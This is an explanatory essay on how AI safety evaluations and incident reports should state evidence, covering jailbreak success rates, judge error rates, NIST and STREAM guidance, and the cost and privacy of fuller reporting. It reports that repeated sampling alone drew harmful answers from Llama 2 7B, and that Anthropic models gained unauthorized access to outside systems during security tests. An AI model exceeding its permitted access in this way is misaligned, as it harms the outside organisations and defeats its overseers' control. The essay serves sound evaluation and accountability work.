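Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a very random setting and without any attack. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they make it doubtful that the sophisticated attack added much.

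The second condition can fail because of the requests. In that set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, clearly not break it for two, and be borderline for seven. A high success rate on these requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

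It can also fail because of the judge, even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. Suppose models A and B each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly.

| | Harmful answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Model B looks much worse only because the judge makes different kinds of mistake about it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and each method of attack. They do not apply their conditions to testing used as an "existence proof", which is meant to find examples of harmful behaviour rather than compare rates.

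### What current guidance asks for

In draft guidance on language model tests from January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details of how they ran the test, and qualify their claims. In a second document, from February, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the benchmark represents. If a model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%. But even if the 100 questions are a random sample from the wider range, the estimate of 80% for that range has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

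STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, covers tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under STREAM, developers should explain how they validated any automatic grader, how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the results are.

These documents are mainly about test scores and offer evaluators little help with reporting a list of incidents or a search that found nothing. METR's proposals for investigating serious incidents are more useful here. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to read complete transcripts and to run AI classifiers over training data to learn how often similar incidents occurred. The transcripts help researchers establish what happened in a known case, and the classifiers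 help them estimate how common such cases are.

### Cost and privacy

Developers can object that fuller reporting takes a lot of labelling, particularly to measure a judge's recall when failures are rare. If the true recall is 90%, an auditor needs about 35 known failures to estimate it to within ten percentage points. With a failure rate of 1%, finding that many by random sampling means reading about 3,500 outputs, which takes nearly 600 hours at ten minutes each.

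This is a good reason not to demand a measured recall for every claim, but the report should still include facts the evaluator already has, such as how many outputs the search covered, how many the judge flagged and how many of those a person read. The evaluator can also write "we did not measure how many cases the monitor misses" without any extra work.

Some checks are also fairly cheap. The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to search 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. At that rate, all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100, though probably less because many of the others were shorter. A person who needed one minute per message could check 300 of the labels in five hours. If those 300 were a random sample and all were correct, the overall error rate would probably be below 1%. The auditor would need separate samples of positive and negative labels to learn how often each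 kind is wrong.

Fuller reporting can also put careful companies at a disadvantage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and that finding out can be very expensive. A company that searches less may therefore have less to report and look safer. Publishing the size and method of the search would reduce this advantage, since readers could tell a company that searched thoroughly and found nothing from one that barely searched.

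Publishing the evidence for particular failures raises more privacy concerns than publishing failure rates. A transcript may contain a user's medical history or reveal a weakness in someone's website, while a rate for a large set usually exposes nobody. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and left out some details. Outside readers can't check those cases, but the government agencies that Anthropic notified could look at their own records.

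An independent reviewer can also see private evidence and publish only the conclusion. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and could have it redacted or anonymized. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. This tells readers more than omitting the information without comment would, but they still have to trust METR's judgment about what was important. METR also let companies withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell from the report whether another company took part and left. METR describes the project as a pilot that was not designed to provide robust accountability.

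### Matching the claim to the evidence

A report can make any of four common claims without overstating its findings if it gives the right evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence to report |
|---|---|
| "This output failed" | The criterion, the relevant part of the record, and who checked it and how. If the record is private, who else has seen it. |
| "At least k failed" | How many confirmed, distinct failures there are, what counts as one, and how many of the verdicts could be wrong. |
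| "About x% failed" | The set of outputs, how the sample was drawn, the judge's error rates on that set or the human labels used instead, and a margin of error. |
| "No others were found" | What the search covered and left out, what it looked for, its recall if known, and how many failures could remain. |

The number of entries on a list is not always a safe value for k, because some entries may not be failures. In the running example, human reviewers kept 95 outputs, of which 88 fail. "At least 95 failed" is true only because the full set contains 100 failures. If only 0.1% of outputs failed, the same reviewers would keep about 16 outputs from a set with ten failures, and "at least 16 failed" would be false.

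The Next Web's full headline was "Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet". In fact, Anthropic had found all four incidents before it began that scan. It was also looking for unauthorized access to other organisations' systems, which is more serious than reaching the internet. A more accurate version would be:

Anthropic has confirmed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A later automated search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as severe. The search may have missed some incidents, and four known incidents are too few to estimate how many it missed.

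That is too long for a headline, but "Anthropic confirms four AI break-ins during security tests" would fit and makes no claim about the total.
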